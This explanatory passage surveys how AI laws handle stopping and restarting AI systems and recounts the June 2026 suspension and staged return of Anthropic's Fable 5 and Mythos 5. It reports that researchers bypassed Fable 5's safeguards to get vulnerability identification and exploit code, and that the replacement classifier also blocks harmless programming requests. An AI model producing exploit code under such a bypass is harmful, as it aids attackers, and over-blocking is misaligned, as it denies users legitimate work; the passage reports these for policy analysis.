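The law offers little guidance on restarts. In the October 2026 version of *The Law of Stop*, Perez surveys forty instruments that govern AI, including statutes, technical standards and company policies. Seven contain binding stopping requirements: the EU AI Act, a California law, two Chinese measures, two Korean acts and a Vietnamese law. Only three of these provide for halting a running AI system, while the other four provide for suspending a service or restricting its use. None of the forty fully covers how the parties should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve and when operation may resume.

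The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require developers to preserve a model's weights and operating data when the government orders a stop. The bill sets no conditions for starting the model again.

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires that a person overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". High-risk systems include those used for hiring or credit scoring, so the invoice agent probably isn't covered. The duty doesn't apply yet. According to National Law Review, an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk requirements to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

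The Act doesn't define a safe state, and Article 14(4)(e) has no equivalent of the machinery rule that a stop lasts until someone resets it. If a button ends an agent's process and a supervisor program restarts it a second later, it is unclear from the wording whether the system came to a halt. Under a separate provision, companies that use a high-risk system must suspend it when they have reason to think it presents a risk, but Perez found no instrument that states who may authorise its return to service or on what evidence.

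### The return of Claude Fable 5

The suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026 shows what a conditional return can look like. A government restricted access to a service and people negotiated its return, with no crash or automatic restart involved.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public, and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to selected partners |
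| June 12 | The US government bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic suspends them for everyone |
| June 26 | The government approves the return of Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
| June 30 | The government lifts its controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended access for all users because it couldn't verify their nationality in real time. The suspension was therefore much broader than the order required. The government had acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards that got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic objected that less capable models could do the same.

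Before the return, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reports that it blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. A US government testing centre examined both the old and new safeguards.

As in the aircraft groundings, there was a fix, an outside test and a return in stages, but nobody had published the conditions for that return in advance. In a statement that Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of its security concern. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a "fragile truce".

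Anthropic and several partners have since begun drafting a common scale for how serious such bypasses are. It would score how much a bypass adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. A government could use those scores to decide when to suspend a model, but the scores don't set a standard of proof for restoring it.
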